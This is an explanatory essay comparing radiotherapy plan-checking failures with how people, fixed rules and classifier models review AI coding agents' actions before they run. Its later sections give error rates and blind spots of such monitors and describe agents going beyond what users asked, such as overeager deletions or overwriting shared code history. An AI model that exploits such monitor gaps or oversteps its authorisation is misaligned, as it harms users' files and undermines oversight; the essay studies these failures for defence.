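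Wrong images can be just as hard to spot. Clarity PSO's *Aggregate Report* (2018), which draws on the same US reporting system, describes a physicist who aligned a patient's PET scan with the planning CT on a laptop away from the hospital. A setting on the laptop differed from the one on the office computers, and the software saved the PET image with left and right reversed. A second physicist happened to notice that the alignment looked wrong. But in the seeded test by Gopan and colleagues, physicists caught none of the wrong CT datasets.

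Sometimes a staff member knows a crucial fact that the planner does not. In *Case Study 12* from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), staff noted a patient's pacemaker at the nursing assessment and the consultation, but nobody followed it up. During planning, someone mistook the device on the scan for a breast expander. A dosimetrist finished the plan and an oncologist approved it before a physicist identified the pacemaker. The pacemaker was visible on the scan, but an earlier course of radiation at another hospital may leave no visible trace.

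Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has nothing to look at. *Failure mode and effects analysis for errors detected during pretreatment physics plan* reports a year of reviews in a Taiwanese department. Physicists found 201 errors in 1,406 reviews, and therapists then found another 140, about 61 of which were missing or wrong reference images. The physicists had caught only three errors of that kind. The department now makes planners confirm that they have sent the images before the review can continue. After this and other changes, the therapists' count of errors in images and the information system fell from 119 to 84 the next year, although the number of reviews fell by only 7%.

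When the plan and the check share wrong data, the error can go unnoticed for years. In 2004 a physicist at CoxHealth in Missouri used the wrong detector to measure the beam of a new treatment system. The measurement understated the beam's strength, and 76 patients received an average of about 50% too much radiation, according to AuntMinnie's *Missouri hospital admits to radiation therapy overdoses*. None had side effects that raised suspicion, and the error was discovered only when a second physicist trained on the system in September 2009, KSMU (2010) reported. A second program using the same measurement would have missed the error in every plan.

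Pennsylvania DEP also lists a smaller error of this type. A patient received 10.9 gray instead of 9 because staff had measured the beam's output incorrectly. The physics review missed the error. Detectors that the physician had requested for use during treatment gave higher readings than expected because they measured the delivered dose directly, but staff recognised the error only after the last of the three sessions.

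A change made after approval gets through because the reviewers saw an earlier version. The New York overdoses began with such a change. At the hospital that confused two patients with the same surname, staff also modified a plan and forgot to move the isocentre to match, so the prescribed dose went to the wrong place. They had caught three other wrong shifts before treatment. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a risk analysis of whole-body irradiation, lists changing a plan after its checks as one way the wrong plan can reach a patient.

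### Wrong entries in automated plans

As software takes over planning, entering the instructions becomes one of the few steps left to people. In a study published in September 2026, Court and colleagues tested whether physicists would notice mistakes at that step. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program designed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The user uploads a CT scan and enters the areas to treat, the prescription, and the margins around the target. The program then draws the outlines and makes the plan.

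The researchers made plans for 20 patients with prostate cancer, half of whom they had chosen as difficult cases, and entered wrong values for five. Two plans prescribed 66 gray to the prostate, where the standard instructions specified 60. Four had a margin of 3 millimetres in every direction. The standard margin around the prostate was 4 millimetres at the back and 6 everywhere else. (One plan had both errors.)

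Five physicists with between three months and ten years of experience reviewed all the plans. They had the standard instructions but not the form showing what the user had entered, because the researchers assumed a busy reviewer might not look at it.

The five physicists reviewed ten plans in each of the two phases. Four found the wrong prescription in the first phase and three succeeded in the second. Nobody questioned a correct prescription. The paper's list of entries shows one wrong prescription in each phase, which would make the detection rate 7 of 10, or 70%. But the paper gives an overall rate of 80%, and its text says that the second phase had two wrong prescriptions. With two, the rate would be 80% (12 of 15) if three physicists found both and the other two found one each. Either way, the result depends on two or three faulty plans.

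The results for margins were much worse. The table works out the number of false alarms from each physicist's specificity.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, of 4 | Correct margins flagged, of 16 | Specificity | Alarms that were real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 14 | 13% | 22% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 63% | 40% |
| D and E | 0 each | 0 each | 100% | No alarms |

Physicists D and E never commented on margins. The other three caught every error, but someone who flagged all 20 plans without looking would also have caught every error, and 20% of those flags would have been correct. Physicist A did hardly better than that.

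Prescriptions were easier to check because the physicists could compare two numbers. The plan does not state the margin, so a reviewer has to measure the gap between two irregular shapes in three dimensions. Two of the physicists used an on-screen measuring tool, and one redrew the margins in the planning system.

In the second phase, the researchers tried to help by adding "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of each target. This gave away the answer, but the physicists paid little attention to the names, possibly because they did not expect to find margins there. Two of the three who checked margins raised fewer false alarms than in the first phase, but the patients were different and each phase had only eight correct margins, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

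In a third phase, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline for comparison, 5 millimetres outside the area that the margin surrounds. This did not improve specificity either. The extra outline came from a different program, and programs draw the same margin slightly differently. It also did not match the standard prostate margin, so a correct target would extend 1 millimetre beyond the outline on most sides and fall 1 millimetre short at the back. A visible gap therefore did not mean that anything was wrong. One physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them in this phase, but only after learning that they were a concern.

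This study was small, with five faulty plans for one type of cancer and five physicists from one institution. Court and colleagues think a larger study would probably reach the same conclusion, because the reviews failed so clearly. I am less confident about the exact rates, which could differ a good deal elsewhere.

The result also depends on the physicists not having the form. If they had seen "3 mm", they could have compared it with the standard margin as easily as they compared the prescriptions.

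The developers are changing the program to fill in each hospital's standard margins and warn users who alter them. These changes are meant to prevent the mistake during data entry, but nobody has yet tested how well they work.

### A plan that agrees with its own inputs

The plans with wrong margins met all their dose goals because the software measured the dose in the target it had drawn from the wrong entry. The plans fell short when the researchers measured the dose in the correct target. The table gives the median dose that at least 98% of each target received.

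| Area treated | Goal (gray) | Target with the wrong margin | Target with the correct margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prostate | 57.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

A second program could have recalculated these doses perfectly and still passed the plans, as long as it used the same targets.

A check that compares a plan only with the plan's own inputs can confirm that the plan follows the prescription, the outlines and the scan, but not that those inputs are right. To check the inputs, a reviewer needs information from another source, such as the hospital's standard margins, the pathology report, a conversation with the patient or a new measurement of the beam.

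A reviewer can find an omission by checking the plan against a list of what it should contain, if the list includes the missing item. To catch a late change, someone has to compare the file on the treatment machine with the version the reviewers approved.

### Checking before the plan exists

Riegel and colleagues found gaps of this kind at Northwell Health. Five of the task group's 46 high-risk failures had no adequate check there:

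- miscommunication about earlier radiation, a pacemaker or pregnancy
- accidentally treating an area again because the records of earlier treatment were missing or wrong
- a poor choice of treatment because of bad coordination with surgeons or other specialists
- a mistaken approval by a physician who was rushed or did not know the case
- failure to monitor a patient's pacemaker during treatment

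Most of these errors happen when information does not reach the people planning the treatment. Staff had reported 710 relevant incidents over two years, and only 38 belonged to the five categories that no check covers. This low count is weak reassurance, since staff are less likely to notice and report an error that no check is designed to catch.

The researchers counted how many of the more common errors the main check had caught. Daily peer review happens before planning, the early physics review happens before the oncologist sees the plan, and the initial plan check happens after the oncologist has approved it.

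| Error | Main check | Caught there |
|---|---|---:|
| Physician's strategy not communicated to the team | Daily peer review | 63 of 69 (91%) |
| Wrong preliminary prescription | Daily peer review | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Planned dose differs from intended dose | Daily peer review | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Wrong target dose | Daily peer review | 61 of 83 (73%) |
| Missing outlines | Daily peer review | 9 of 18 (50%) |
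| Poor plan | Early physics review | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Wrong side of the body | Initial plan check | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Treatment device left out | Initial plan check | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Wrong field parameters | Initial plan check | 10 of 32 (31%) |

Together, these figures give 78% for peer review and 47% for the two physics checks. The difference partly reflects the type of error, because a wrong field parameter may be harder to spot than a wrong prescription. It also reflects reporting habits, because dosimetrists run the peer review meetings and report the discrepancies that come up, while staff elsewhere may correct a mistake without reporting it.

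Another advantage of peer review, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that reviewers question the inputs themselves. Mistakes also take less work to correct at this stage because the planner hasn't started.

The UK may be relying on the same kind of check more often. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report*, outlining errors rose from 3.4% of reported near misses in 2019 to 4.7% in 2023, and staff usually found them during peer review or plan checks.

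An early physics check on every plan is harder to justify. *Implementation and Evaluation of a TG-275 Key Recommendation* (2022) describes a department where staff tried one and felt that waiting for it took more time than they saved by avoiding rework on the few plans with errors, partly because dosimetrists now had their own checklists and automated tools. Early checking is most valuable for the outlines and the prescription, because later checkers tend to assume they are correct.

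Hospitals still need late checks because some mistakes are made after the early ones. At Northwell Health, therapists caught many of the errors that the physics checks had missed. *Common error pathways* also counted who discovered 173 cases of flawed approved plans or wrong shifts in the patient's position. Therapists found 76, physicists 45 and physicians 23. Five were found because the patient asked a question.

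### The same errors in an agent's actions

A proposed action can go wrong in each of these ways even if the command does exactly what the agent intended. The following examples are invented.

- Input error: a manager asks an agent to pay a supplier $6,600 instead of $6,000. The agent prepares a payment of $6,600, and a checker who compares it with the request finds no difference.
- Wrong dataset: an agent writes a correct command to delete old test records, but aims it at the live customer database instead of the test copy.
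- Missing information: lawyers have told staff by email to keep a project's files for a court case. The agent has no access to the email and prepares to delete the files on the usual date.
- Omission: an agent prepares to move a database to a new server without backing it up first. Each command is correct, so a checker who reads them one at a time finds nothing wrong.
- Shared systematic error: an agent and a checking program both take the exchange rate from the same outdated table, and both arrive at the same wrong payment.
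- Change after approval: a checker approves a command that runs a script, and someone edits the script before the command runs. The command still matches the approved text, but it now does something else.

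## Why reviewers stop looking closely, and what helps

In the two studies by Gopan and colleagues, physicists missed between a third and almost two-thirds of the errors in the plans they reviewed. Some of those errors were hard to see, but reviewers also have reasons not to look closely: most plans are sound, the planning software is nearly always right, and someone else will check the plan too. A person who approves an AI agent's commands is in a similar position, and may have to answer hundreds of requests in one session.

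### Several causes of the same miss

Suppose the isocentre is in the wrong place and a physicist approves the plan anyway. There are at least five possible causes:

- Automation complacency: the physicist barely checks the isocentre, because the planning software usually gets it right.
- Automation bias: a checking program marks the isocentre as correct, and the physicist believes the program over the images.
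- Fatigue: it is the last of many plans that day, and the physicist's attention has dropped.
- The low-prevalence effect: the physicist has not seen a wrong isocentre for months, and people often miss things that rarely appear.
- Reliance on another checker: the physicist expects the therapists to notice the problem when they take images before treatment.

These causes overlap but need different remedies. A break might help a tired physicist, but not one who skips the isocentre check because they expect the therapists to do it.

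Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on the first two causes in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning, or to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

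Alberdi (2009) argues that "complacency" is often the wrong word for relying on a computer. How much people rely on one depends on the case, their skill and the program's design, and doing so can be a reasonable decision under uncertainty. A physicist with 20 minutes per plan can't check everything, so it makes sense to skip the items that are almost never wrong.

It is hard to know what is almost never wrong. Petragallo, Luximon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical physicists' perceptions of weekly chart checks*, interviewed 19 US physicists, one of whom said that "the machine is not going to let you have the wrong MU". That is true if the danger is that the machine will depart from its instructions. But in Edinburgh the machine delivered exactly the number of monitor units (MU) in the patient's record, which was twice what it should have been.

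### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Expertise does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists on the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where cancer was common.

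How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Plan review also has rare targets. The physicist in Kiel found an error in roughly one plan in ten, but a reviewer may go years without seeing a particular dangerous error, such as a plan made on the wrong patient's scan.

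Some of this behaviour is logical. Let p be the share of cases that contain an error. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should raise an alarm when the evidence favours an error by more than:

(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the cases contain an error and 99 when 1% do, so a faint sign that justifies an alarm in the first situation does not justify one in the second. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is only about 0.1, and the reviewer should stop for even a slight suspicion. The specialists became worse at finding cancers when cancers were rare, although a missed cancer is just as serious in either setting.

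Psychologists disagree about what else makes people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappear if people can correct a hasty answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from June 2026, proposes that people's minds drift from the task when targets are rare. The first explanation is more encouraging for plan review than for agents, because a physicist can reopen a plan before treatment, but a reviewer can't withdraw approval from a command that has already deleted files.

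### When two nurses check the same medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, particularly if the drug is dangerous. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of this practice, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. Most of the 13 did not record whether the second nurse checked independently.

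In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

| Type of check, where the rules required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed: one nurse shared information that could influence the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
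| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always followed the double-checking rule, but the second nurse almost never reached an answer independently. For doses covered by the rule, the odds ratio for an error with a double-check compared with no double-check was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so double-checking might have cut the odds by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. The non-independent checks took about 350 hours in total, averaging 6.4 minutes each.

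Double-checking looked more effective when it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times the odds in the others (0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful already, and observational data can't show which explanation is right.

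The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides very little evidence about how well independent checking works. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed with the earlier review that good studies were lacking, but argued that hospitals should still use independent double checks selectively.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared the two methods in 41 two-hour simulations. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors. Each pair worked under both conditions, with one nurse checking alone or both checking separately. Nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double-checks.

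Adding a second nurse improves detection, but by less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss 11.4% (0.337²), and together they would find 88.6%. Errors that are hard for everyone probably explain part of the shortfall. Another part is social loafing, making less effort because someone else is doing the same job. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

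These newer nurses found 67.0% of the errors with a double-check and 73.0% with a single check, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses found 82.5% with a double-check and 63.2% with a single check. The trial included 640 chances to find an error in 1,160 doses, a far higher rate than on a real ward, so the low-prevalence effect could make both kinds of check less effective in practice.

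Staff may also skip much of the check. In a simulation with opioid drugs, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

Radiotherapy staff rely on one another in a similar way. Petragallo and colleagues interviewed 19 physicists, of whom 13 did not routinely look at patients' set-up images during the weekly check, and nine said this was the physician's job. They may be right, since physicians know more anatomy. But if a hospital counts the weekly check as a second look at those images, they are probably being checked only once.

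### People approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

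Like hospital incident records, these reports show how approval fails, but not how often.

Someone who approves every request may not trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. People can also misjudge the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

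Experience changes how people supervise agents. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving each command. This approach would not stop a harmful command that runs before they notice it.

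According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% were safe. Testing whether users notice dangerous requests requires deliberately inserting some among the real ones.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on screen with an obviously dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

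| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The program caught 89% of the commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 89.6%. They caught 137 of the 937 that the program blocked (15%), so the commands the program missed seem to have been harder for people too.

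Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, so people working on their own projects might be more careful. Even if those people caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless requests after seeing so many. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached the later requests more often, so part of the drop would come from differences between testers rather than from time spent working.

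### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

The AAPM's 2024 report describes training in which physicists practise on simulated plans with planted errors. *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop* (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 online workshop where more than 100 people tried this. Participants had 20 minutes to review each of two cases. In one, the patient had an undocumented pacemaker in the path of the radiation. The other had a badly drawn target and an inconsistent prescription. The share of participants who found each error ranged from 21% to 92%.

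Of the 53 people who gave feedback, 96% considered the cases an effective training tool, but the workshop did not test whether participants found more errors afterwards. The detection rates, which varied widely, are more useful because a department can use them to see which errors its staff are likely to miss.

There is better evidence that planted targets help while people are working. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in a block or scattered among the ordinary ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

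In a further experiment, the students looked for both T and O. The improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Planting wrong prescriptions in a physicist's work might therefore do little to help the physicist catch wrong scans.

The number of planted targets was also very high. When all 50 extra trials contained a T, the share of trials with a target rose from 10% to 25%. If 1 plan in 100 had a serious error, a department would need to add 32 false plans for every 100 real ones to reach 25%. Nobody would accept that much extra work, but a few false plans a month might not affect attention.

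Results elsewhere are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

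Airports in many countries insert false weapons into images of passengers' bags and use the results to decide which screeners need more training. Hospitals could justify planting errors in treatment plans for the same purpose, even if the errors don't keep reviewers alert. Staff would need a reliable way to remove the false plans before treatment.

### Checklists for automated plans

*Development and validation of a checklist* tested physicists on plans made by the Radiation Planning Assistant, the program that Court and colleagues also used. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained an error, and found 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%).

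Without the checklist, the physicists were worst at noticing a wrong overall dose level. They found 25% of those errors without it and 75% with it. But every physicist used the checklist in the second round, after practising on similar plans in the first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers also took the planted errors from the risk analysis they had used to write the checklist, so the checklist might help less with errors nobody had thought to list.

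Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tried it on trainee physicists, this time randomly assigning who would use it. Eight trainees without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and six with it found 21 of 30 (70%). The difference could be due to chance, or to some people dropping out of the checklist group, since those who stayed may have been more diligent.

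The short list is still worth using, because reviews took about the same time with a checklist as without. But it did not solve the hardest problem, which was noticing that the dose failed to cover part of the intended area. None of the eight trainees without the list noticed this, and only one of the six with it did. A checklist can remind someone to look at an outline without teaching them what a correct one looks like.

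### Giving routine comparisons to software

The University of Michigan automated 19 of the 33 items on its physicists' checklist. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the university's Plan-Checker Tool did in about 3 seconds what took a physicist more than 4 minutes by hand.

Physicists found no more errors a day with the tool than without it. They recorded 4.9 a day before its introduction (182 on 37 days) and 4.2 a day afterwards (184 on 44 days). However, treatments delayed by planning or data errors fell from 121 in six months to 48.

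The number of errors physicists find depends on how many there are and how closely they look. Planners were also supposed to run the tool, and if they corrected some errors themselves, fewer would have reached the physicists. A steady count could then mean physicists were catching a larger share. Covington and colleagues believe they were, because the tool made errors easier to see. The drop in delays supports this but doesn't prove it, because two months after introducing the tool, the department also gave therapists a new checklist, which prevented some of the delays.

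Planners at the Cleveland Clinic have to run an automatic check before they can prepare the plan report, according to Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020), in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document*. Other programs prevent certain errors by naming the beams or inserting the treatment couch automatically. Therapists reported errors in 3.4% of plans in the two years before the check began and 1.5% in the four years after. The rate of serious errors and near misses fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The error rate was already falling before the check began, so the check may not explain the whole drop.

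These programs find only the errors they are written to check for. When Semeniuk and Wroe added a check of the scheduled imaging to their program, the share of plans in which it found an error rose from about 25% to 55%. The increase probably came from errors the program had not checked for before, rather than from worse plans.

### Shorter sessions and fewer requests

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They may have been tired, or they may have learned to expect harmless requests. Shorter sessions would help if they were tired, but might not change what they expected, because the requests in the next session would be just as harmless. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some testers a break after 25 requests and planting the dangerous command at a random point.

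Asking reviewers fewer questions may be more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. People may reject plans over taste rather than danger, but they seem to read them. OpenAI has also reduced requests by having a separate agent review some actions in place of the user, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

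Better prompts could make the remaining requests easier to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo an action, which would give people a reason to slow down for the few requests that matter. A prompt could also list the files that a command would delete, since the list is easier to understand than the command itself.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to have checkers record their own answer before they see the first one. The 2026 trial with nurses shows that separate checks can find more errors than a single check. It did not compare them with checks in which the second nurse had already seen the first nurse's answer, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from hiding that answer.

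Visual search experiments give another reason for caution. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which Taylor and colleagues told people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This removed the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. But people now picked an item in every image, including those with no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned.

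Asking a physicist to name a plan's most suspicious feature may not be enough if the physicist can then dismiss it. Asking for a number should work better. If a physicist calculates 255 MU before seeing the planner's 364, software can compare the two and stop the plan until someone explains the difference. For an agent, a user could specify in advance which folder a task should change, and software could stop any command that reaches outside it. In both cases, the person answers while still paying attention, and no one has to notice the mismatch because software checks for it.

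### Relying on the checking program instead

A serious objection to automated checks is that people may start to trust them too much. This happened at Michigan, where two of the delays after the tool's introduction involved bolus, a layer of material placed on the skin to change the dose near the surface. The tool had reported the bolus status correctly, but staff had not read the report. Semeniuk and Wroe also advise against giving trainees a checking program from their first day, because they may never learn to find errors without it.

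An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a physicist working alone finds 60% of all errors. A new program finds 90% of the errors within its coverage, but the physicist now relies on it and finds only 20% of those it leaves. If the program covers a share c of all errors, together they find:

c × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) + (1 − c) × 0.20 = 0.20 + 0.72c

| Program's coverage | Errors found by program and physicist |
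|---:|---:|
| 40% | 49% |
| 56% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% |

Below about 56% coverage, the department would be better off without the program. The total can also hide a dangerous change. At 80% coverage, the department finds more errors overall, but its detection rate for errors the program doesn't cover has fallen from 60% to 20%.

Much of the protection need not depend on anyone's attention. If a program adds the treatment couch to the plan automatically, nobody has to remember it. If a mismatch blocks treatment, the protection doesn't depend on someone reading a report, although someone could still override the block without good reason. Software also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

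That reply does not cover the errors the software can't find. Semeniuk and Wroe's program leaves physicists to judge whether the planner used the right scan, whether the outlines are sound and whether the patient has had radiation before. Physicists may do this better because they spend less time on routine comparisons, or worse because they trust the program. A department can find out which by planting errors the program doesn't check for, both before and after introducing it.

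## How agent actions are checked before they run

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the approval requests they reviewed, so developers can't rely on approval prompts alone. Coding agents now combine these prompts with fixed rules and a second AI model, and researchers are testing trial runs in a disposable copy of the user's files. These methods differ mainly in what the checker can examine.

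### The instruction, the plan, the action and its effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server by deleting old log files. A checker can examine four things before the agent deletes anything. The details in the table are invented.

| What the checker examines | In this example | An error it could find | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Delete the old logs" | The user hasn't said how old | Anything the agent gets wrong later |
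| Plan | List the logs, delete those over 90 days old, restart the server | A restart that nobody asked for | A wrong folder name in the final command |
| Proposed action | `rm -r /data/logs/2025`, which deletes a folder | The wrong folder | A contract that someone saved in the right folder |
| Predicted effect | 412 files deleted, including a contract | The contract | An effect outside the area the prediction covers |

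An agent's plan lists the steps the agent intends to take. It is much less exact than a radiotherapy plan, and the agent may depart from it, so a user who approves the plan has not checked each command.

Monitoring happens after an action has run, so it can protect later work and reveal patterns across many sessions, but it can't bring back a deleted file. For example, Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which a program approved them. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the approval method may not explain the whole difference.

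### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the software pauses the agent, shows the user the proposed action, and runs it only if the user agrees. The user may have information that no program has, such as who owns a folder. But the prompt often shows too little for the user to judge the action, and people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely.

Users can choose how often an agent asks for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three common settings: it can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond a permitted area, or never ask. Claude Code has moved away from prompts. By November 2026, its interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

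### Fixed rules outside the model

A rule enforced by the operating system works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project folder. If a command tries to write elsewhere, the operating system blocks it. Network access is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to reach expected websites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

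Persuasion can't override a fixed access rule, but the rule works only with simple facts, such as a file's location or a website's address. It doesn't account for the agent's reason for deleting a file, and a sandbox that allows edits to a project can't prevent the agent from ruining the project with those edits.

Many of the rules people care about don't fit this form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, where users write instructions for Claude Code. A program estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and human annotators' labels suggest that the true share is well below that. For instance, permission patterns can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains.

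A rule can also allow too much. In June 2026 Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered Python or similar tools, which can run almost any code. Auto mode ignores such broad permissions, because otherwise the most powerful commands would run without its review.

### A second model that reviews each action

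Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review in stages:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow the action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
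4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision. It also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. However, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up.

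Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier in March 2026:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both answers | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The overeager actions are 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user asked for. The 17% is therefore about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The second answer removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick answer caught.

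In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, an agent told to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) might overwrite the code's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These false alarms are less disruptive than false alarms in a hospital, because the agent can usually try another way without involving anyone.

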